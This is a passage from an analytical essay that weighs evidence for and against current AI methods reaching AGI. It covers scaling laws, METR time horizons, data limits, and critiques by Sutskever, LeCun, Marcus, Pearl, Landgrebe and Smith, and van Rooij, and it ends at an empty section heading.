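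Even so, OpenAI recently proposed a version of the loss as a public measure of progress. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that in December 2026 the company published its base models' *perplexity* over time. Perplexity is $e^L$, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. A loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7. Perplexity would be a useful check on whether pretraining is still improving, but using it to forecast AGI would require knowing how it relates to what a model can do, which is still unknown.

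Researchers have already argued at length about that relation. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which models scored close to chance through several increases in size and then improved abruptly. It called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't. If abilities arrive without warning, the next larger model might gain any ability that current models lack. That possibility encouraged some people and frightened others.

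Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the abruptness often came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability $p$ scores $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises steadily from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from under 1% to 11% to 60%. When the researchers gave partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps turned into smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities on one large benchmark appeared under one of two scoring rules, and they produced similar jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough rule.

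This explained most of the mystery, but abilities remained hard to forecast because an employer usually needs the whole answer to be right. A score of zero may hide steady improvement, so a model's complete failure at a task is weaker evidence against scaling than it seems. But optimists can no longer cite unexplained jumps as a reason to expect a missing ability to appear by itself.

### METR's time horizons

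A more direct way to measure ability is to ask how long a task a system can finish. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the best-known measure of this kind at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt a set of tasks, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. (The average is a geometric mean, which keeps one very slow person from dominating it.) Each model then attempts every task, usually six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

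$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $k$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. At $t = h$ the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, and has nothing to do with how long the model runs, which is usually much less than the human time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the organisation updates as it tests new models, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, trace a remarkable rise:

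| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From the first row to the last, the horizon doubled at least eight times in about three years, or once every four and a half months. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, although a correction in March lowered the recent horizons by up to 20%. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people with long timelines should reconsider once AI completes multiweek software projects unaided. An 80-hour project is a little over two doublings beyond 16 hours, so at four months per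 doubling, AI would be able to complete such projects half the time in about nine months.

Steady improvement could produce growth like this. If a task is a chain of steps and any mistake is fatal, a system that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps. If its error rate halves, it has the same chance of completing 138. This is only a rough picture, because real agents can notice and fix some mistakes, but it shows why the length of tasks that AI can complete could double without any new kind of intelligence.

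Marcus cited GPT-5's lukewarm reception in 2025 as a sign that scaling was fading. The models released since then make it hard to argue that AI progress in general is fading. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus now credits much of the recent gain to code interpreters and other tools around the models, which he doesn't count as scaling. Current methods, as the term is used here, include these tools, so his point matters for explaining why AI improves but not much for whether current methods will be enough.

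His complaint that 50% is a low bar is stronger. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is about 4 hours at 80% success and at least 16 hours at 50%, which fits the curve above with $k$ close to 1. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the model would reach 95% only on tasks of about 50 minutes and 99% only on tasks of about 10 minutes. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to grow similarly. That may be right, but METR can't measure the 99% horizon without many more tasks, most of them very short.

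The individual values are also uncertain. Lee notes that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and too few remained to set an upper limit. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks and about three and a half hours on the second. In May 2026 METR warned on its chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the chart could no longer rank the best models.

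The trend in METR's time horizons has proved more robust than the individual values. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, including attempts where people failed. A systematic error in those times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The author couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the doubling time could also be wrong.

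Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the rise from GPT-4 to o1 less impressive than it looks. But it doesn't explain the rise from 40 minutes to at least 16 hours, which took little more than a year and lies almost entirely outside that range.

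METR resumed its measurements with harder tasks in November 2026. The title of the update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) summarizes it fairly: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially on a task set that now includes much longer tasks.

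### Running out of text

Both the scaling law and the time horizons depend on developers being able to keep feeding their models. Pretraining uses text that people have written, and people write only so much. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the useful stock of public human text comes to about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. (The first version of the paper, in 2022, had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026.)

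The scaling law suggests that the limit on text is less serious than it sounds. In Epoch's version of the formula, the data term contributes about 0.075 to the loss at 1.4 trillion tokens and would contribute about 0.01 at 300 trillion. If the formula holds that far out, a developer who has used all the text would gain almost nothing from more text of the same kind. A shortage of text would therefore matter less than whether predicting text is enough to reach human-level general intelligence.

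Developers can also use the models they have to make new training data, but they have to do it carefully. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose information about rare cases and eventually produce nonsense. Developers can avoid this by adding information the model didn't have, which an automatic checker does by discarding failed attempts.

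Reinforcement learning uses the same principle. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero on mathematics and programming problems, rewarding it for correct answers and giving it no worked solutions from people. Its success rate on a hard American mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. For problems whose answers can be checked automatically, the hard limits are now computing power and the supply of good problems, rather than the supply of human text.

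### From checkable tasks to everything else

Most work doesn't come with a checker, so the case has to extrapolate from tasks that do. Epoch AI finds that several measures of AI progress sped up around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, but warns that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that they also involve no other people, rarely limit resources, and seldom penalize mistakes. He concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace most knowledge workers.

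Programming isn't the only area in which AI is improving. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to other areas, including self-driving and the operation of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. However, the data were poorer than for software, and most of these tasks could still be scored automatically.

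The November update tested models on tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America reports. The results fit the view that reinforcement learning mainly improves performance on tasks where someone can check the answer. They also fit the view that judgment is improving from a lower base, as other abilities did, and a single round of tests can't distinguish between the two views.

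Figures from inside the AI companies suggest a large gap between benchmark tasks and ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) calculates from company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart would predict tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and someone who knows the project may be as much as ten times faster. If that accounts for the full factor of ten, the remaining gap is three- or fourfold, or only about eight months of progress at the rate METR measures. Naam's more damaging claim is that the horizon on real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would imply. If this continues, the gap will widen and eight months of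 progress won't close it, but four months of data from one company can't establish that it will continue.

Researchers have demonstrated that more computing power and data lower the loss over a wide range of scales, that reinforcement learning greatly improves performance on tasks with a checker, and that the length of software tasks AI can complete has grown exponentially for several years. The evidence that this progress will extend to work without a checker is partial, and some of it is unfavourable. Expecting current methods to produce a machine that could learn an unfamiliar occupation as a person does is an extrapolation, and neither the loss nor the length of software tasks AI can complete measures progress towards it.

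## The case that current methods lack something essential

Some critics of current methods claim only that AGI needs a few more ideas, which researchers will find within deep learning, the general practice of training large neural networks. Others make the much stronger claim that a system built on predicting text will never reach AGI, however much engineers improve it, because the foundation is wrong. Ilya Sutskever makes only the milder claim, though people often quote him as if he agreed with Gary Marcus. When an interviewer suggested that one function might be too hard for a network to learn, Sutskever called this a lack of faith and said there was "nothing deep learning can't do".

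### A few more ideas

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In Dwarkesh Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025, he says researchers tinkered from 2012 to 2020 and then scaled up their models from 2020 to 2025. They scaled because more data and computing power reliably produced a better model, which made pretraining a low-risk way for companies to spend money. He thinks the field has now returned to an "age of research", since the data is finite and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

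Sutskever's main complaint is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He imagines two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most of us would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first. He also suspects that developers, without quite meaning to, choose reinforcement-learning tasks that resemble the public benchmarks. This would help explain why models' test scores are so much more impressive than their usefulness.

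Sutskever infers that people have a better method of learning than current models, because they learn mathematics and programming from far less material. He accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years, but programming is too recent for evolution to have prepared us for it. He thinks a machine could have the better method too, unless neurons turn out to do much more computation than we think. His inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because mathematics may draw on older abilities, such as spatial reasoning, that evolution did have time to shape.

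Sutskever says he has opinions about what the better method is but can't discuss them freely. Nobody outside his company can test them, so his claim has the same weakness as Altman's claim to know how to build AGI.

Sutskever has also revised his forecast. In the interview he said that current work would "go some distance and then peter out". The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that three days later he wrote on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. The revised forecast is harder to refute, because continued progress no longer counts against it. He expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years.

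By July 2026 Sutskever was ready to scale up again. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," he said when SSI announced a deal with Nvidia that would give it about ten times as much computing power. According to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), SSI had not yet released any notable models or papers. Other investors are making similar bets. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites *The Economist*'s count of 29 new research labs that raised $23 billion over two years. Just over half of them had published any code. The funding shows that investors take the idea of a missing ingredient seriously, but not what that ingredient is.

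Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, took a similar position in October 2025. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy*, that the remaining problems are "tractable, but they're still difficult". He based his estimate of a decade on about 15 years of watching how other people's predictions turned out. "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me," he said (quoted in *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported this as a forecast that AGI was at least a decade away. But Willison (2025) points out in *Andrej Karpathy* that the interview began with agents, by which Karpathy meant something you could hire like an employee or an intern. Karpathy is candid that the figure is a feeling, so there is no method behind it to check.

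Google's researchers name much the same gaps but sound more optimistic. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the company's Gemini models, said around its developer conference in May 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. He thinks they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Hassabis, who listed similar unsolved problems in April, told the conference that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity". The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports both remarks.

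These four people agree that something is missing, yet their forecasts range from about two to twenty years. The milder claim is therefore little help in predicting when AGI will arrive. That depends on how hard the missing ideas are to find, which nobody knows how to measure in advance.

It is also hard to distinguish a missing idea from ordinary engineering. In 2022 a critic could fairly have said that language models had no way to reason at length or to learn from whether their solutions worked. Developers have since added both, and both now count as current methods. The same improvement may therefore support the critic's claim in 2022 that current methods lacked something essential and an optimist's claim in 2026 that they don't.

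The people who think the foundation is wrong disagree about which part is wrong. Yann LeCun, who helped invent deep learning, objects to making text prediction the core of the system, but the alternative he is developing would still be a neural network. Marcus wants to add explicit symbols and rules. Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for his work on probability and causation, wants machines to have explicit models of cause and effect. LeCun and Marcus weren't always allies. After Marcus published an article called "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022, LeCun wrote that not even cars with AI-powered driving assistance were hitting walls. Marcus (2025) quotes the remark in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*.

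### LeCun's compounding errors

In talks he gave in 2023, LeCun argued that a system that writes one token at a time can't be made reliable. Suppose that each step has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, that the errors are independent, and that the system can never get back. The chance that an answer of $n$ steps is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

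With an error rate of 1% per step, the system completes 100 steps correctly 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that long answers would keep failing until researchers redesigned the system.

The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that the system can't get back is wrong. A programmer who makes a mistake usually sees an error message and fixes it, and a model that can run its own code can do the same. If the system catches and corrects a fraction $c$ of its errors, the formula becomes

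$$P(\text{correct}) = \big(1 - e(1-c)\big)^n$$

If a system makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects 99% of its mistakes, it completes 1,000 steps correctly about 90% of the time. If it makes mistakes at the same rate but corrects only 90% of them, it succeeds about 37% of the time. A system's ability to notice its mistakes therefore matters about as much as its error rate.

LeCun's argument implied that models would keep failing at long tasks, but METR's time horizons have since grown from minutes to many hours in models that still write one token at a time. LeCun could answer that reinforcement learning, reasoning time and tools amount to the redesign he asked for. This is partly right, but developers added all three to the kind of model he said could not be fixed.

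The exponential form of LeCun's formula has held up better than his conclusion. If a system fails at a constant rate, its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is $2^{-t/h}$, where $h$ is its 50% time horizon. If we take Claude Mythos Preview's horizon as 16 hours, this predicts 80% success on tasks of about 5 hours, and METR estimated about 4. So failures may still accumulate over a long task roughly as LeCun described, but at a rate more than 250 times lower than GPT-4's.

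His argument is strongest for tasks where mistakes are hard to see. A bad business plan, unlike a broken program, doesn't produce an error message. Repeated checking may also not help, because a system can introduce new mistakes while correcting old ones. Sutskever describes a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

### Marcus and the limits of the training data

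By 2026 LeCun was giving a different reason for his view. He argued that you show intelligence when you solve a new problem without prior training, and he paraphrased the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." Marcus has made a similar argument since the 1990s. He holds that neural networks interpolate, meaning they do well on problems that lie between examples they have seen and fail on problems outside them. On this view, a system that can only interpolate will never have general intelligence, because the world keeps producing new kinds of problems.

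A simple case shows what he has in mind. Suppose we train a basic network to copy numbers in binary, but show it only even numbers, which all end in 0. During training, the program changes the weight $w_{ij}$ between input $i$ and unit $j$ according to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = \delta_j \, x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the value of the input and $\delta_j$ measures how much a change in the unit's total would change the loss. The last input is always 0, so the weights attached to it never change, and the network learns nothing about what that input means. It does learn that the last digit of the answer is always 0. If we then give it 7, which is 111 in binary, it will probably answer 110, which is 6. A child who had copied only even numbers would still know how to copy a 7.

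*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, a forum post from early 2023, uses this example to separate memorising from understanding. The post acknowledges that the example applies to the simplest kind of network, and mentions claims that transformers, the design behind today's language models, partly avoid the problem. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, so what it learns about copying in one place can carry over to another.

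One commenter on the post objects that arguments like this would also show that people aren't generally intelligent. The commenter writes that you can probably play chess, but you couldn't fold a protein even if someone described the rules to you. Failing at an unfamiliar task doesn't prove that you merely memorised the familiar ones.

The word "interpolate" is also ambiguous. A problem described by 100 yes-or-no features has $2^{100}$ possible versions, or about $10^{30}$, so nearly every version a model is given will be missing from its training data. If interpolation means handling only close copies of training examples, Marcus's claim is false, because models routinely handle new combinations. If it means handling any new combination of familiar parts, the claim may well be true, but most human work would also count as interpolation, including much of mathematics. Critics need to say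 which problems lie outside the training data before they see the results, or they can redescribe every success as interpolation.

The forum post noted that GPT-3 could play decent chess but couldn't find its way through a small maze described in words, and took this as a sign that it had memorised many chess positions and had not learned to search. Three years later, GPT-6 Astra got through ARC Prize's maze game by writing a program to find routes. Developers had plenty of time to add mazes to the training data, so this doesn't prove that the model understands mazes in general. But the failure clearly wasn't a permanent limit, and critics who cite a model's latest silly mistake should expect later models to avoid many of the mistakes they cite.

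Belova, Kansal and colleagues made a more careful version of the claim in March 2026. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, they argue that language models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and programming, where people have already worked out precise concepts for the models to learn. They write that the current approach "fails to generalize well" in other fields. The models' poor results on METR's November tests of judgment are consistent with this.

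But mathematics and programming also have automatic checkers, which might fully explain the models' success there. To tell the two explanations apart, we need fields that have precise concepts or a checker but not both. Lawyers have spent centuries refining their concepts, but no program can reliably check whether a legal argument is good. In an unfamiliar game, the player knows when she has won, but nobody has told her which concepts to use. Astra's success at ARC Prize's games is some evidence that the checker matters more. If so, the models' weakness elsewhere comes mainly from a lack of feedback, which developers might be able to supply, and much less from an inability of networks to go beyond their data.

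So the strong version of Marcus's claim has failed. The weaker version, that models become less reliable as problems differ more from their training data, remains plausible. Only tests on new kinds of problems can show how fast reliability falls.

### Pearl on observing and acting

Pearl wrote in *The Book of Why* (2018) that deep learning had given us machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence". He argued that deep learning fits patterns in observations, and such patterns can't show what causes what. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl* applies the remark to GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, but Pearl made it when the transformer was a year old and no one had built a large language model.

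Imagine a town where half the days are stormy and the needle of a barometer is low on exactly those days. Anyone who keeps records will find that

$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{needle low}) = 1$$

If you push the needle down with your finger, though, the weather takes no notice. In Pearl's notation, where "do" means forcing something to happen,

$$P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{needle low})) = 0.5$$

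Now imagine a stranger town where the needle controls the weather, so pushing it down brings a storm every time. This town's records are identical to the first town's, so no analysis of the records alone, however many years they cover, could tell you which town you live in. A system that only fits observations can't know what its own actions will do, so it can't plan.

This is mathematically beyond dispute, but whether it applies to a language model depends on what the model learns from. Text records the results of interventions as well as passive observations such as barometer readings. People have pushed barometer needles and written down what happened, medical journals report randomised trials, and repair manuals explain what goes wrong if you overtighten a bolt. A model trained on such text can learn what the experiments found without performing any of them.

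A critic can reply that the model has learned only what people say about causes. This makes little practical difference for questions that someone has already answered. It matters for new questions, but current systems can also learn about causes by acting. A model fixing a program changes a line, runs the program and observes the result, which is an experiment in Pearl's sense. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model according to the results of its actions, so part of its training data comes from intervention.

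Pearl's argument implies that systems trained only on passive observations will fail when they have to work out the effects of an action. Current systems are a poor test of this, because they no longer learn only from passive observations. They do solve small causal problems. For example, Astra worked out what its moves did in games that came without instructions, and coding agents find the causes of bugs every day. But experiments are easy in these settings, because an agent can reset a game or rerun a program as often as it needs to. An epidemiologist can't restart an epidemic, so she has to combine limited data with assumptions about what could have caused what. We can't tell from success at games whether models can do this reliably. Pearl may turn out to be right about such problems, but he would need an argument that doesn't assume the systems learn only from passive observations.

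### Scaling alone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote in *AI scaling myths* (2024) that there is "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". They think people have misread the scaling research, which shows that prediction error falls predictably with scale but gives little evidence about whether a model will gain an ability it doesn't yet have.

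*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* sets out the case for scaling that such critics dispute. In this argument, a machine that could answer any question as well as a person would have general intelligence. Answering a question means predicting the next words, and models predict better as they grow. So if we keep making them larger, we should eventually get AGI.

The post replies that the same reasoning would apply to a lookup table. Suppose a program stores every passage it has seen and predicts whichever word most often came next. With enough text, its predictions would become arbitrarily good. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different passages of 20 tokens, and people have written only about $3 \times 10^{14}$ tokens of useful public text, so the table could never get enough text in practice.

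Nobody thinks a language model is a lookup table, and the post calls its own example silly. Still, the example shows that optimists need to show how fast models improve, not just argue that they will eventually improve enough. DeepMind and Epoch AI have measured that rate for prediction error, but optimists can't yet give one for the abilities that make up general intelligence.

Waiting until models predict text as well as people do wouldn't solve this, according to the post, because GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018, already did so and was clearly not a general intelligence. People are surprisingly bad at guessing the exact next word. A commenter fairly replies that we don't care about exact wording, and that people may be much better at predicting what would make sense. But the loss measures exact wording, so no particular value of it marks human-level intelligence.

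The best reply to the post is that internet text includes a lot of reasoning, and the simplest way to predict it may be to reason. The post's author answers that training needn't find the simplest way. A network might instead learn a huge number of shallow rules that together produce convincing text. The author compares this to a random forest, a method in which many simple decision trees vote on the answer. A large enough forest would probably write quite well and keep improving with more data, yet few people would expect it to become an AGI. The thought experiment is useful, but nobody has built a forest that writes like GPT-3, so we don't know whether one could.

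The post pointed out that language models can't add to their long-term memory after training, and that further training tends to make them forget what they knew. Its author predicted that the solution would need "some insight or idea that does not yet exist". Nearly four years later, learning from experience is still on Hassabis's and Vinyals's lists.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is harder to judge, because no leading company tested it by relying on larger models alone. In 2025 and 2026, developers also put great effort into reinforcement learning, reasoning time and tools. Marcus had already declared in February 2025 that "pure scaling has not worked". He cited Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which used 15 times the computing power of Grok 2 and still made mistakes in basic mathematics and spelling. But no scaling law ruled out such mistakes. By DeepMind's formula, 15 times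 the computing power would lower the loss of a model like Chinchilla by only about 0.08. The companies' heavy spending on other methods is better evidence for Marcus, because they would have had much less reason for it if they had believed that size alone would be enough.

Still, "scaling alone won't reach AGI" is a much weaker claim than "current methods won't reach AGI", because current methods include more than scaling. Even if Marcus is completely right about pure scaling, a combination of large models, reinforcement learning, reasoning and tools could reach AGI.

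Marcus also made the broader claim and gave a testable reason for it. He wrote that extra reasoning time would probably not be enough. Companies were demonstrating it on mathematics and programming, where they can produce huge amounts of verified data, and he thought it was unlikely to work as well in the open-ended real world. Models have since improved enormously in both fields, while METR's results in other fields are mixed. If models start to improve as quickly at tasks without a checker as they have at programming, Marcus will have lost his best argument against current methods.

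## The case that no computer program can get there

LeCun, Marcus and Pearl all think a better-designed machine could have the intelligence that current ones lack, but Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think no machine ever will. In their view, nobody has found the path to AGI because there isn't one. They made this case in a 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, and they restate it and answer their critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026).

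### Minds as complex systems

Their argument runs as follows:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. So no computer program can reproduce the behaviour that makes up human intelligence.

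A complex system, in the technical sense used here, evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. A jet engine is complicated but not complex in this sense, and engineers can write down equations for it. Faster computers wouldn't help with a complex system, because we lack an adequate model for them to run.

The formal core of the argument concerns *ergodicity*. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking across all possible cases:

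$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, because the average of the two factors is 1.05. But a typical player, who wins half the time, loses about 5% a round, because $\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949$. After 100 rounds, average wealth has grown about 130-fold, while the typical player has about 0.5% of her money left.

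Machine learning has a similar difficulty because training reduces a model's error on past examples, but theory guarantees a small error on new cases only if they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so new cases will always come from a different distribution. They conclude that nobody can adequately sample human intelligence and that no machine can learn it.

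The missing guarantee is a real weakness of machine learning, but a system can succeed without one, as people do. Landgrebe and Smith themselves write that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, an ability they call intelligence. They therefore need to explain why a brain can do this and a program can't. Non-ergodicity alone doesn't explain the difference. In their own example, a simple program that stakes a quarter of its wealth each round multiplies that wealth by 1.125 or 0.9, and typically grows richer by about 0.6% a round. They say that such a simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. That's fair, but it means their argument still depends on its second step.

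Even if the second step is true, it doesn't follow that no program can perform as well as a person. A program can do a person's work without being a mathematical model of that person. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without any model of his brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that intelligence needs the whole system, since even a partial disruption such as intoxication impairs it. The effects of intoxication show that a brain needs most of its parts, but other intelligent things might not need the same parts.

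The argument has also done badly in one area where we can check it. In a 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argued that people in a dialogue keep creating new contexts and changing their intentions in ways that AI models can't emulate. Four years later, most of GPT-4.5's judges took it for a person. The conversations were short, and a long negotiation would be a harder test, but contexts shift in short conversations too.

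### Whether a computer could simulate a brain

Some of Landgrebe and Smith's opponents argue that because brains exist, AGI on a computer is possible. They rely on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. (David Deutsch, who proposed this version, had a quantum computer in mind.) If the brain is a finite physical system, a computer could simulate it.

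Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is physical, but they object that the principle is a conjecture and that a simulation would need the right equations and an exact starting state. Nobody could measure that state for a brain, because it would include roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.

They are surely right about the measurement, but it supports a weaker claim than the one they defend. They call their thesis "modal and universal", meaning that it covers every machine that could ever exist. Our inability to obtain a model in practice doesn't show that it can't exist. AI companies also aren't looking for such a model, since an LLM doesn't simulate particles.

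They add that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system, and so couldn't predict an open environment. But a person's life is also a single trajectory, and people can't predict an open environment either. An exact simulation of a good accountant would do the accounts as well as she does and learn a new job as quickly, so it would be an AGI under almost any definition.

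Their reply to the universal approximation theorem is better. They make the familiar point that the theorem gives no method for finding the weights, and also note that it applies to fixed functions, whereas the right response to a situation may change as the world changes. A network can take recent events as part of its input and respond differently, but the theorem doesn't show that the network will learn to do this well.

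### What bad benchmarks can show

Critics also point to rising benchmark scores. Landgrebe and Smith respond by citing OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from public software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and had found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some reference solutions from memory, and it said it would stop publishing scores on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code, leading models scored about 23% when it was released, while comparable models scored above 70% on the older set. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer tasks are also longer and harder.

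Memorised solutions inflate models' scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which lowers them. The audit is therefore a good reason to distrust the score, but it doesn't establish that the true figure is much lower. Landgrebe and Smith write that the benchmark failures don't vindicate their thesis, because a broken instrument can't show that what it was meant to measure is absent.

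Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail at "token sequences that are absent from their training material" on tests that developers can't train for and that examiners constantly renew. They probably mean new kinds of situation, since the literal prediction is already false. Nearly every long passage that models handle is new to them. ARC Prize built its games to test something close to new kinds of situation, and GPT-6 Astra did very well on them five weeks before the essay appeared. Landgrebe and Smith don't discuss the result. They could say that small games with fixed rules aren't complex systems, but then they should name a test that would qualify.

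### A proof from complexity theory

A second group of critics accepts that the mind may be a kind of computation, and so that a program for it may exist, but they think the difficulty is finding it. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims in its abstract to prove formally that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable".

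They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program $A$, no larger than her computer's memory allows, that satisfies

$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon$$

Here $s$ is a situation, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains the behaviours a person might show in that situation. The fraction is the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be humanlike, and $\epsilon$ is a small margin above it. Dr. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of success. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning.

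They prove that the problem is *NP-hard*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution that shows the answer is yes. One such problem is whether a driver can visit 50 towns in under 1,000 kilometres. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size $n$, such as $n^3$. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give us a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method exists for any NP-hard problem, though nobody has proved it. The known methods generally need time that grows more like $2^n$ in the worst case. At $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million and $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$.

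The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive a supply of inputs, each with the answer 0 or 1, and must decide whether some small, efficient program gets every answer right or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. You are promised that one of the two is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable.

Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a quick learning method. We could run it several times on the data from Perfect-vs-Chance and test each program it produced on fresh examples. If any of them beat guessing, we would know that a perfect program exists, and if none did, we would know that it doesn't. That would give us a quick way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, but there isn't one, so Dr. Ingenia can't have a quick learning method.

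Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call present systems "decoys" and expect them to be wrong in exponentially many situations, however much the systems improve.

### Where the proof goes wrong

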